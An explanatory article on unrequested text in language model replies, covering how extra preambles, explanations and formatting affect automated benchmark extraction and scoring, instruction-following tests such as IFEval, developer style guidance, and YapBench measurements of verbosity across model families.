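# Unrequested content in language model answers, and why it makes automated evaluation harder

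## How an automated evaluation turns a reply into a score

Unrequested content is text in a language model's reply that the user did not ask for and that is not needed for a correct, clear and sufficient answer. It may be a greeting before the answer, an explanation after it, or a sixth item when the user asked for five. A person can usually skip the extra text, but a program that has to find the answer in thousands of replies and mark each one right or wrong may pick out the wrong words or find no answer.

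A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To write a reply, the software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. After its initial training, a model that receives a question may continue with more questions. Instruction tuning, a later round of training on requests paired with suitable responses, makes the model usually answer instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, mostly with reference answers, on which researchers compare models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

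An evaluation counts as automated when no human judges the individual answers, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Automation lets evaluators put the same questions to many models at low cost. However, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

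### The evaluation pipeline

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write a benchmark score as a chain of functions, each working on the output of the one before:

*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

The evaluation pipeline consists, from the inside out, of the dataset *D*, the prompt *P*, the inference procedure *I* by which model *m* generates a reply, extraction and scoring *E*, and aggregation *A*. The model is only one input, so a change at any stage can move the score while the model stays the same. In an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, a single choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

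A dataset item might ask which gas makes up most of the air and offer four options: A, oxygen; B, nitrogen; C, carbon dioxide; D, argon. The dataset also stores the reference answer, B. A prompt template presents the question and options and adds the instruction "Answer with the letter only." This instruction sets the requested format, the form the prompt asks the answer to take.

Small choices in the prompt can greatly affect a model's score. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) scored several models on the science questions of the ARC Challenge benchmark in two ways, once by giving the question alone and comparing the full text of each answer, and once by listing lettered options and comparing the letters. Switching to letters raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7 to 81.3 percent and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's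 from 38.0 to 26.6 percent. The order of worked examples in the prompt can also have a large effect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) put the same five examples before 1,000 MMLU questions in five different orders, and the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 percent.

The model then generates a reply. One model might reply "B", while another replies "Great question! The answer is B, not A, because nitrogen makes up about 78 percent of the air." Both replies give the right gas, but two settings determine how much of each reaches the scorer.

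The token limit caps the length of a reply. SecEval, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, sets it at five tokens, which is enough for "B" but would cut the longer reply off at about "The answer". Verma tested different token limits on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, keeping the model, prompts and scoring fixed. At 8 tokens, every reply reached the limit and accuracy was 0.08 percent. At 256 tokens, 59.2 percent of replies reached it and accuracy was 51.55 percent. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2 percent reached it and accuracy was 93.18 percent. The text cut off was mostly useful work, because these problems need intermediate steps, but a preamble also counts toward the limit.

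A stop sequence is a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. Some benchmarks use the line break, which makes sense if the answer is a single letter. If the second model had put "Great question!" on its own line, generation would have stopped there, leaving no letter to score.

The remaining text goes to the extractor, the program or model that picks the answer out of a reply before scoring. Many extractors are regular expressions, patterns that a program searches for in text. *Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering* (2026) gives the usual reason for using an extractor, which is that instruction-tuned models often put a greeting or an explanation next to the answer letter. The paper recorded a reply as "No match" when its patterns found no valid answer.

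Extractors differ in where they look for the answer. The rule in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid option letter, and otherwise works backwards through the lines looking for a letter that stands alone. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe several rules that rely on conclusions tending to come last. One searches for an option such as "(B)" near the end of the text, and another takes the last single capital letter. The researchers found that the choice of rule can change how the models rank.

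A language model can also extract the answer. *Promptception* (2025) first tries to match a pattern and, if that fails, has GPT-4o mini infer the intended option from the reply. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmarking platform for Arabic, includes a prompt that tells a model to return the answer unmodified and remove all unrelated text.

### The main ways of scoring

Many different strings can express the same answer. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of language model evaluation. Solving it automatically is circular, because the best tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. The common scoring methods only partly get around this problem, and each works only for certain kinds of replies.

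Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals the reference string, usually after simple clean-up such as ignoring capitals. It suits replies that contain only the answer. *Standard Scorers*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, also lists looser versions. One checks for the reference at the beginning or end of the reply. Another accepts the reference anywhere in the reply and ignores capitals by default. This is reasonable when the reference is a word like "Paris", but if it is "B", the wrong answer "A, because oxygen is everywhere" would pass because the word "because" contains a b.

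Token overlap gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The reply "B" scores 1 on all three. The longer reply has 18 words, of which one matches, so recall is still 1, but precision is 1/18 and F1 is 2/19, or about 0.11. Every additional word lowers the score, whether it is padding or part of a helpful explanation.

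Scoring by letter probability needs no written reply at all. The program feeds the model a prompt, often ending in "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The highest counts as the model's answer. For options longer than one token, the program adds up log probabilities:

log *P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the text of one option. The sum tends to fall with each added token, so raw sums often favour the shortest option. Evaluators may divide by length to compensate, and scoring single letters instead of the options' text avoids the problem.

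Scoring a reply from its first-token probabilities brings another problem, because the method assumes the model was about to write a letter. Suppose a model gives "Great" a probability of 0.90 as its first token, B 0.06, A 0.02, and C and D 0.01 each. The program records B. If it also rescales the four letters to add up to one, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* does when measuring confidence, B rises to 0.60. The record doesn't show that the model would probably have opened with a compliment. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives a worse case, in which a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C" has a valid option letter as its first token, but not the letter the model goes on to suggest.

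*My Answer is C* (2024) concluded that first-token scores heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write. The gap depends on the model and the prompt. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B scored 30.2 percent on MMLU by first token and 50.8 percent by its written answers, while Mistral-7B scored 53.2 and 53.6 percent. Using a chat template, the markup that separates a user's text from the model's, Verma scored Qwen3-14B by its first letter and got 21.1 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. With a plain prompt and five examples, letter probabilities gave 75.8 percent, close to the 77.2 percent for written answers.

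The method is still useful for models without instruction tuning, which may not write a readable answer. But many commercial services do not release the probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues point out, so evaluators of those models have to work from the text.

When a reply is code, the scorer can run it against unit tests, which are small programs that call a function with known inputs and check what it returns. Any function that returns the right values passes, however it is written. But a Python file that opens with "Sure, here is the function:" stops with a syntax error before the first test, unless an extractor has removed that sentence.

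A judge is a language model that grades replies or chooses between two of them. It can assess freely worded replies, but the result depends heavily on its instructions. Under the judge prompt in *BALSAM*, for example, the best outputs closely match the reference "in content and style", so the judge could mark down a correct but chatty reply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking a judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

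### Two replies to one question

With B as the reference answer, the methods that apply to a written letter would record the following.

| Method | "B" | "Great question! The answer is B, not A, because…" |
|---|---|---|
| First character of the reply | B, right | G, not an option |
| First option letter standing alone | B, right | B, right |
| Last option letter standing alone | B, right | A, wrong |
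| Exact match on the whole reply | Right | Wrong |
| Token overlap (F1) | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Judge, asked whether the answer is correct | Right | Right |
| Judge, asked whether the reply follows the instruction | Right | Wrong |

The judge's entries assume that it makes no mistakes. A first-letter rule can mean two things. It can mean taking the first letter of the reply, which is G in the longer reply. With four options, G is not a valid answer, but with ten options, A to J, the program would record it as the model's choice. The rule can also mean searching for the first option letter that stands alone. This gives B for the longer reply, but only because the reply names the right option before the wrong one. "It isn't A, it's B" would give A. The last-letter rule handles that sentence correctly but fails on "B, not A".

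Aggregation then combines the item scores into one number, most simply accuracy, the percentage of items marked right. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions correctly and wraps 40 of the answers in a sentence. Exact match gives a score of 60 percent, and a judge of correctness gives 100 percent. If a strict extractor finds no answer in the 40 sentences, the score is 60 percent when the evaluator counts those replies as wrong, as Jo and colleagues do, and 100 percent when the evaluator leaves them out. The choice of which replies count in the total is called the denominator rule. The averaging method can also change the score. On MMLU, pooling all the questions gives a result several percentage points different from averaging the 57 subject scores, according to Biderman and colleagues.

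Whether the 60 percent score is a mistake depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The 40 wrapped answers are all correct, but they fail on format compliance, which is whether a reply has the requested format. If the benchmark is meant to test knowledge of science, marking them wrong is a measurement error. If the replies go to software that accepts only one letter, each of the 40 would break it, and the low score is fair.

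The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, and to measure its components separately or in a way that keeps one from distorting another's result. Verma likewise recommends using a single validated extraction procedure for all models, except in studies of formatting itself. Published scores often mix the correctness of an answer with its formatting, and outsiders can hardly separate the two without the extraction code or the model's outputs. If one model replies "B" and another replies with a sentence, a difference in their scores may therefore reflect a difference between the models or only the way their answers were measured.

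## What counts as unrequested content

Unrequested content is text that the user did not ask for and the answer does not need. An evaluator has to identify this text to separate what a model knows from its habit of adding sentences.

Under the first condition, implied requests count as requests. A user who asks for a formal letter has also asked for a greeting and a sign-off, and a user who writes "explain" has asked for an explanation. Deleting a sentence is a practical test of the second condition. If the answer is still correct, clear and sufficient, it did not need that sentence. Deleting everything that meets both conditions leaves the minimal sufficient answer, which may be one letter or three pages long.

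### The main kinds

Suppose a user writes, "Write a Python function that doubles a number." A model could add any of the following to the function.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Preamble or sign-off | "Sure, here is the function:" or "Hope this helps!" |
| Restated question | "You want a function that doubles a number." |
| Explanation | "The function multiplies its input by two." |
| Caveat | "If you pass it text, it will repeat the text instead." |
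| Formatting wrapper | A code fence, which is a line of three backticks before and after the code |
| Extra item | A second function that triples a number |
| Alternative answer | The same function written another way |
| Offer of further help | "Would you like me to add tests?" |

Whether text is unrequested depends on the prompt as well as the kind of text, because a user can ask for any of these things. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes some test prompts that require the model to repeat the request word for word before answering, and others that require it to end with a postscript. When the prompt requires the model to repeat the request, leaving it out is a mistake.

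A code fence around an answer is an unusual kind of unrequested content because it carries no information. Many chat windows display fenced code in a box, which makes it easier for people to read. But a program that runs the reply as Python would fail at the first backtick.

### Six categories of information

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much energy long replies consume, contains the most detailed attempt to sort the contents of replies. The researchers started with a 1973 taxonomy that divides information into relevant, irrelevant and redundant, and expanded it to six categories after inspecting 300 replies from different models.

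To find out how common each category is, two of the researchers labelled stretches of text in another 500 replies, drawn evenly from ten models and five question-answering datasets. A single reply could therefore contain several categories.

| Category | What it covers | Approximate share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | A concise answer to the question, right or wrong | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Context that adds to the user's knowledge | 21% |
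| Irrelevant information | Text unrelated to the question, including repeating patterns | 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | The steps that lead to the answer | 11.5% |
| Conversational enhancement | Politeness and offers of further help | 5.2% |
| Redundant information | Summaries and rephrasings of what the reply has already stated | 2% (the remainder) |

Both researchers marked the first 50 replies, and their agreement had an F-score of 0.764, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed mainly about redundant information, where a repeated point was often mixed in with the answer or with something new. Only one person judged each of the other 450 replies, so the small share for redundant text is the least certain figure in the table.

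Conversational text takes up little space, but it can come before the answer. In about 19 percent of the replies, the minimal answer did not come first, usually because the model opened with a pleasantry. An extractor that reads only the first character or line can fail on these replies.

The shares also depend on the questions and the models. When questions asked for a fact from a supplied passage, replies consisted mostly of the minimal answer. Replies to open questions contained more additional information and more conversational text. Much of the irrelevant text came from two model families, Llama 3 and Phi-3. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers left out opinion questions because the minimal length of an answer to them is hard to determine.

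The categories describe what a piece of text does, regardless of what the user asked for. An explanation goes under "reasoning or explanation" even if the user wanted one, so the other 58 percent is not the amount of unrequested content.

Unrequested content can still be welcome. Poddar and colleagues compare it to business class on a flight, where the passenger's basic need is to arrive on time and the comforts are pleasant but cost more. They accept that users may like the added context, but argue that models should give minimal answers by default because long replies use more energy. The categories can be useful even to a reader who rejects that recommendation.

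### Length, errors, reasoning and missing questions

Four other properties of a reply are easy to mistake for unrequested content.

A reply's length alone doesn't show how much of it is unrequested. A three-page reply to a request for a three-page essay may contain nothing extra, while a five-word reply to a question that needs one word may be mostly extra. In the same study, GPT-4o mini's replies averaged about 123 tokens on DOLLY, a dataset of varied instructions, where the human answers averaged 68. On TweetQA, which asks for facts from tweets, the averages were about 23 and 4. The model's replies were therefore almost six times as long as the human answers on TweetQA, but less than twice as long on DOLLY.

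Excess length corrects for this by subtracting the length of the minimal sufficient answer:

excess length = max(0, length of the reply − length of the minimal sufficient answer)

Excess length is only a proxy for unrequested content. For example, the minimal sufficient answer to "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and when did it come out?" is "Jane Austen, 1813", which has three words. The reply "Sure! Jane Austen." also has three words, so its excess length is zero, even though "Sure" is unrequested and the date is missing.

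Unrequested content is a separate fault from incorrectness. If a user asks for the capital of Australia in one word, "Sydney" is wrong but contains nothing extra. "Canberra, which has a lovely lake" is correct, but the user didn't ask about the lake. If the extra text is false, the reply has both faults.

Visible reasoning is harder to classify because deleting it gives a misleading result. A reader can delete the steps of a model's long calculation and keep a correct final number, but the model might not have reached that number without writing those steps, as on the school mathematics problems for which Verma varied the token limit. Text that the model needs to reach a correct answer is not unrequested content, even if the reader has no use for it.

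A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the final answer cannot have helped produce it. Reasoning that comes before the answer may have helped, or it may be as unnecessary as the working for 2 + 2, Poddar and colleagues' example for their reasoning category. An evaluator can find out by running the same questions with and without the reasoning and comparing accuracy.

Reasoning can also distort comparisons of length. Poddar and colleagues measured two DeepSeek models that write out long reasoning before answering. On DOLLY, their outputs averaged 586 and 669 tokens, compared with 152 for Gemma-2-9B, which does not write out reasoning first. Reasoning made up 65 and 74 percent of the DeepSeek totals. The answers alone averaged roughly 206 and 175 tokens, so reasoning accounted for most of the difference from Gemma.

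Finally, unrequested content can be confused with a failure to ask a necessary question. Suppose a user asks what time it will be in Tokyo when it is 3 pm "here", without saying where "here" is. If the model replies "Midnight", it adds no extra text, but it guesses without support that the user is in London in winter. The user did not ask for the question "Which city are you in?", but it does not count as unrequested content, because the model cannot give a sufficient answer without it. It would count if the user had already mentioned London and the date.

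### Stated limits and unstated expectations

The prompt "Write a function that doubles a number, and return only the code" sets an explicit limit. An explanation after the function breaks that limit, and anyone with the prompt and the reply can confirm this. Without "and return only the code", the same explanation would at most exceed an expectation that the user never stated. Some users would want the explanation and others would skip it.

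A reply that breaks an explicit limit has failed to comply with the requested format. To mark down a reply for exceeding an unstated expectation, the evaluator has to decide whose expectation it was and what it was based on. The setting sometimes makes this easy. If a program uses a model to fill a 60-character title field, three paragraphs are clearly unsuitable, even if the prompt doesn't state a limit.

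Unrequested content and broken limits often occur together, but either can occur alone. A user who sets no limit can receive a correct answer followed by four paragraphs of trivia, which is unrequested content without a broken limit. When a user asks for "the number only" and the model needs several lines of working to get the number right, the working breaks the limit but does not count as unrequested content.

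### How a program checks compliance

A program can check many explicit limits. IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built at Google in 2023, uses 25 types of instruction that simple code can verify, such as a minimum number of words, an exact number of bullet points, no commas, or an entire output in JSON (a structured text format that programs can read).

IFEval excludes by design any instruction with no clear standard. One example in the paper is a request to give detailed reasoning but "not overexplain". This is about as direct a request to avoid unrequested content as a user could make, and IFEval cannot test it.

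To make the prompts, the researchers took basic tasks and attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to each. They used a language model to find and remove combinations that made no sense, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. They also had a model reword the prompts, because a fixed wording would not have shown whether a model could follow an instruction or only recognise a phrase. Finally, they checked and edited the results by hand, which left 541 prompts.

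The strict score applies the checking code to the reply exactly as the model wrote it:

strict(*r*, *i*) = 1 if reply *r* follows instruction *i*, and 0 otherwise

Checking for an exact string can fail replies over trivial details. Suppose the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold. In markdown, the simple markup that many models use for formatting, bold text has two asterisks on each side. A person reading the formatted email would see the right ending, but a program checking whether the raw text ends with that exact sentence would fail the reply because the text ends with asterisks.

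Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which also checks edited copies of the reply. There are three edits:

- remove markdown asterisks
- remove the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- remove the last line, in case it is a sign-off such as "Hope it helps."

The program can make or skip each edit, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. The reply passes if any version passes:

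loose(*r*, *i*) = 1 if strict(*t*(*r*), *i*) = 1 for at least one of the eight transformations *t*

A reply with a one-line greeting, valid JSON and a one-line sign-off fails the strict check because the output as a whole is not valid JSON. It still fails when the program removes only the greeting or only the sign-off, but it passes when the program removes both. A reply with a two-line greeting would fail even then, because the program removes at most one line from each end.

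The loose score can pass replies that should fail. If the limit is 50 words and a reply has two 40-word paragraphs, each on its own line, deleting the first brings the reply under the limit, even though that paragraph was part of the answer. Zhou and colleagues warn of this problem with word counts and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

They report both scores in two ways. The instruction-level score is the percentage of individual instructions that a model follows. The prompt-level score is the percentage of prompts in which it follows every instruction. If a model follows two of three instructions in one prompt and the only instruction in another, it scores 75 percent by instruction and 50 percent by prompt. The first two models tested, in 2023, had the following results.

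| Model | Prompt level, strict | Prompt level, loose | Instruction level, strict | Instruction level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

When the scores are converted into numbers of prompts, GPT-4 failed 125 of the 541 under the strict score, and 13 of those passed under the loose score. PaLM 2 S failed 308, and 21 of those passed under the loose score. Greetings, sign-offs and asterisks therefore explain only a small part of these failures. The figures don't measure how often the models added such text, because a greeting has no effect on a check for, say, a particular keyword.

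In one example that Zhou and colleagues print as a success, the user asked for a funny name for a new time zone and told the model to repeat the request first. The model repeated the request and gave a name, then added an explanation of the joke, four more names and a wish that the user would find them amusing. The reply followed every instruction that the program could check. Under the definition used here, everything after the first name is unrequested content.

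Later tests cover a wider range of instructions. IFBench, released in 2025, has 58 types of constraint, each with its own checking function, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as more challenging than IFEval. The same paper uses FollowBench for instructions that code cannot verify. A judge grades the FollowBench replies, so the test can include instructions about style, but the judge's errors affect the scores.

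Some evaluators now also check expectations that the user never wrote down. The report on *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, keeps the strict and loose scores but treats what it calls implicit instructions as a precondition. A reply scores zero if it is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it follows. Almost any user would object to these faults, but a zero for a polite opening sentence would be much harder to justify.

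### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish some of their own expectations. OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The company uses it in training and evaluation, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists two default behaviours from the first version, dated May 2024, that apply to unrequested content. Models should be "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", and they should support the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use, because a person in a conversation and a program reading the output may need different replies.

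In the current version, dated October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, such as faithfulness to human intent, and removed most of the detailed style guidance, according to the company's release notes as collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports from the changelog that style should now depend more on users' preferences. This gives an evaluator more reason to judge length by what the particular user wanted, rather than by a single correct length set by the developer.

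OpenAI also wants its models to look beyond the literal instruction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the new version's extended discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of a request. The passages he quotes warn that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases the user did not foresee, and that one that privately decides what the user "really" wants replaces the user's judgement with its own. Adding a useful warning may serve the spirit of a request, but so may leaving out an explanation that the user never explicitly refused.

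OpenAI's product changes are easier to interpret, because they show that the company evidently regarded some of its models' usual replies as too long. In May 2026 it adjusted GPT-5.5 Instant to produce fewer replies that were overly long or heavy with bullet points. On the day it published the new Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give more concise and less flattering replies to people on the free and Go plans or not signed in, but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI also acknowledges, in a passage that Cornelißen quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the document is not a reliable description of their actual replies.

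Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say it describes in detail the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and plays a crucial role in training the model. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. An approach based on character leaves the model more discretion over whether to include a particular caveat in a reply.

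### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply to "Great question!" but harder to apply to text that tells the reader something important. Text is never unrequested content if the answer would be false or misleading without it. If the answer would still be true but some readers would need more, whether the text counts as unrequested depends on the reader.

**A correction of a false premise.** A user asks in which year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. The reply "1921" gives the right year but confirms a mistake, since the award was chiefly for his work on the photoelectric effect. The correction in "1921, but not for relativity" is therefore part of a correct answer, while a paragraph on how physicists received relativity would be extra. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

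Some false premises have no effect on the answer. A user might mention a trip to "Sydney, the capital of Australia" and ask what 30 degrees Celsius is in Fahrenheit. The answer is 86 whether or not the model corrects the geography. The user may welcome the correction, but it is still unrequested content.

**A model may add a note because the requested format rules out a correct answer.** Suppose a user asks for the five countries that border Portugal, as a JSON list of exactly five names and nothing else. Portugal borders only Spain, so a list of five names must include false entries or repeat Spain. A one-line note explaining the problem would break the requested format, but any correct answer would also break it.

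The note is therefore not unrequested content, even if the reader is a program. The program may still reject the reply, but whether the model should get credit for it is a separate scoring question. The prompt writer can avoid the conflict by allowing a shorter list, adding a field for problems or, in a multiple-choice test, including an option such as "none of these".

**A safety warning beside a dangerous command.** On Linux, the command `rm -r photos` deletes the folder "photos" and everything in it without moving anything to the trash. For someone new to the command line, "You can't undo this" may be the most important sentence in the reply, and an answer without it would be insufficient. The same warning is unrequested for a system administrator, who already knows this. General advice to be careful with computers would be unrequested for both readers.

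If a program runs the reply directly, a warning in ordinary English protects nobody and may cause an error. Whoever set up the program has to provide protection another way, such as a confirmation step before any deletion. The model could also put the warning in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the command. If the model was told to return only the command, a separate warning breaks that instruction even when a beginner needs it, and an evaluator should record both facts.

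The current Model Spec has a related principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which matters most when the model itself carries out an action. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved this principle to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The model should therefore tell people about harmful side effects by default, but an experienced user can turn these warnings off.

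**An ambiguous word with two translations.** The German word "Schloss" can mean "castle" or "lock". A user who asks for an English translation of the word alone will probably need both meanings, with a few words to tell them apart. This fits the new Spec's approach to ambiguous questions, which, according to Mowshowitz, is to cover the possible readings where the model can.

A program that places one translation in each cell of a spreadsheet has no use for the second meaning. Its designer should supply the surrounding sentence or allow the model to mark a word as ambiguous, because the word alone doesn't show which meaning is correct. If the user had written that the Schloss stood on a hill above the town and had 40 rooms, the meaning would be clear, and "lock" would be unrequested content for both a person and a program.

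## How much models add, and how model families differ

How much text a model adds is easiest to measure on very simple requests, because people can mostly agree on the shortest good answer. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) introduced YapBench, a benchmark of 304 such requests, and tested 62 models on it. They also ran 14 of the models in a separate reasoning mode, so the ranking has 76 entries.

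### How YapBench measures excess length

The prompts fall into three categories. Each prompt has a baseline, which is the researchers' version of the minimal sufficient answer.

| Category | Prompts | Example | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear input | 60 | ":):):)" | "Could you clarify your question?" |
| Short factual question | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
| One-line code | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | `wc -l file.txt` |

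If the researchers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer to a prompt, they rewrote or removed the prompt.

The YapScore for one prompt is the reply's excess length in characters, max(0, reply length − baseline length). If the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space, the 34-character reply "1984 was written by George Orwell." scores 34 − 13 = 21. The reply "Orwell" is shorter than the baseline, so it scores zero. The researchers counted characters because different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

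They then took the median score, *Y*, in each category and averaged the three medians to get the YapIndex:

YapIndex = (*Y*(unclear) + *Y*(facts) + *Y*(code)) ÷ 3

For GPT-5.2, this gives (190 + 49.5 + 21) ÷ 3 = 86.8 characters. The median keeps a few very long replies from dominating the score, but it can also hide them. A model that added 20 characters on 60 percent of the prompts in every category and 5,000 on the rest would have a YapIndex of 20.

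The researchers sent each prompt to the model in a new conversation without a system prompt (instructions that a company or developer can place before the user's message). They counted only the visible reply, not any reasoning that the service reported separately.

### Results by category

The YapIndex ranged from 22.7 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The median of the 76 entries was about 274 characters, or roughly 45 extra words on prompts that needed only a short phrase or a single command. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Jupiter". Gemini 3 Pro also gave the planet's mass, its diameter and the number of Earths that would fit inside.

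| Model | Unclear input | Facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 Fast have similar overall scores but add text to different kinds of answers. Grok 4 Fast added almost nothing to one-line code, but it added about three times as much as GPT-5.2 to factual answers. GPT-5.2 added most when the input was unclear.

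Unclear inputs can produce long replies. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the element molybdenum, the angle of rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. Extra text around code is more often instructional. When asked for the Git command that displays the status of a working directory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave `git status`, then explained its output, printed an example and listed variations.

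Small differences in rank mean little. The researchers estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their prompts. GLM-4.7 ranked fourth with 66.3 characters, but its margin of error was ±40.8, a range that includes the scores of more than a dozen other entries.

A model's release date is also a weak predictor of how much it adds. Across 57 models with known dates, newer models tended to have a slightly higher YapIndex, but the correlation was 0.21, so a linear fit on release date accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation. By contrast, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year for models without reasoning and five a year for reasoning models. These findings can both be true because total output can include work that a hard question needs,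 while YapBench measures only the excess in visible replies to easy questions.

The models that add the most text are not always the most expensive. Borisov and colleagues multiplied each model's extra tokens by its token price at the end of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's extra text cost the most, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 had the third-lowest YapIndex, but its extra text was still among the ten most expensive, at $1.39, because its tokens cost more.

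### What a character count leaves out

The baselines depend on judgement. One example in the paper gives "0°C" as the minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius, while another gives "0", which makes "°C" count as excess. A few characters hardly matter when models differ by hundreds, but they could change the ranking of models that add almost nothing to code. Choosing a baseline for an unclear input takes more judgement. A user who typed "42" as a joke might prefer GPT-5.2's reply, which mentioned the novel and then asked for context, to a bare request for clarification.

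YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct. "Jack London" would be a wrong answer to "Who wrote 1984?", but it would score zero because it has only 11 characters. Borisov and colleagues left out the check because almost any instruction-tuned model can answer such easy questions. That assumption is reasonable for the answer, but the extra text can still be wrong. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 kilometres, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, at 2,377 kilometres. YapBench counts that false statement the same as a true one of equal length.

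Useful additions also count as excess. Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica as the world's largest desert and explained that scientists define deserts by low precipitation, not heat. Without that explanation, a reader who expected the Sahara might have taken the correct answer for a mistake.

The count excludes markdown characters, including the backticks of a code fence. A model that always wraps one-line code in a code fence can therefore score close to zero and still fail every time in an evaluation pipeline that expects bare code.

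### Whether families have stable habits

The YapBench results partly support the common view that some companies' models are chatty and others' are terse. The table groups the results by developer. It includes only developers with at least four models and leaves out the additional runs in reasoning mode.

| Developer | Models | Lowest YapIndex | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (Grok) | 4 | 70.2 | 112.2 | 284.5 |
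| OpenAI (GPT and o-series) | 19 | 22.7 | 115.5 | 269.7 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 5 | 97.0 | 285.0 | 401.2 |
| Google (Gemini) | 7 | 210.5 | 326.5 | 539.8 |
| Meta (Llama) | 4 | 312.8 | 329.3 | 350.5 |
| Mistral AI | 4 | 361.0 | 416.6 | 449.0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 264.0 | 518.0 | 725.3 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 4 | 66.3 | 670.6 | 1,427.0 |

Every OpenAI model had a lower YapIndex than every Llama or Mistral model, and the four Llama models' scores were within 38 characters of each other. But the GLM family includes both the wordiest model and one of the tersest, so knowing that a model belongs to it barely helps predict its score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 333.2. They added similar amounts to unclear inputs, and most of the gap came from one-line code, where their medians were 23 and 643.5 characters, respectively.

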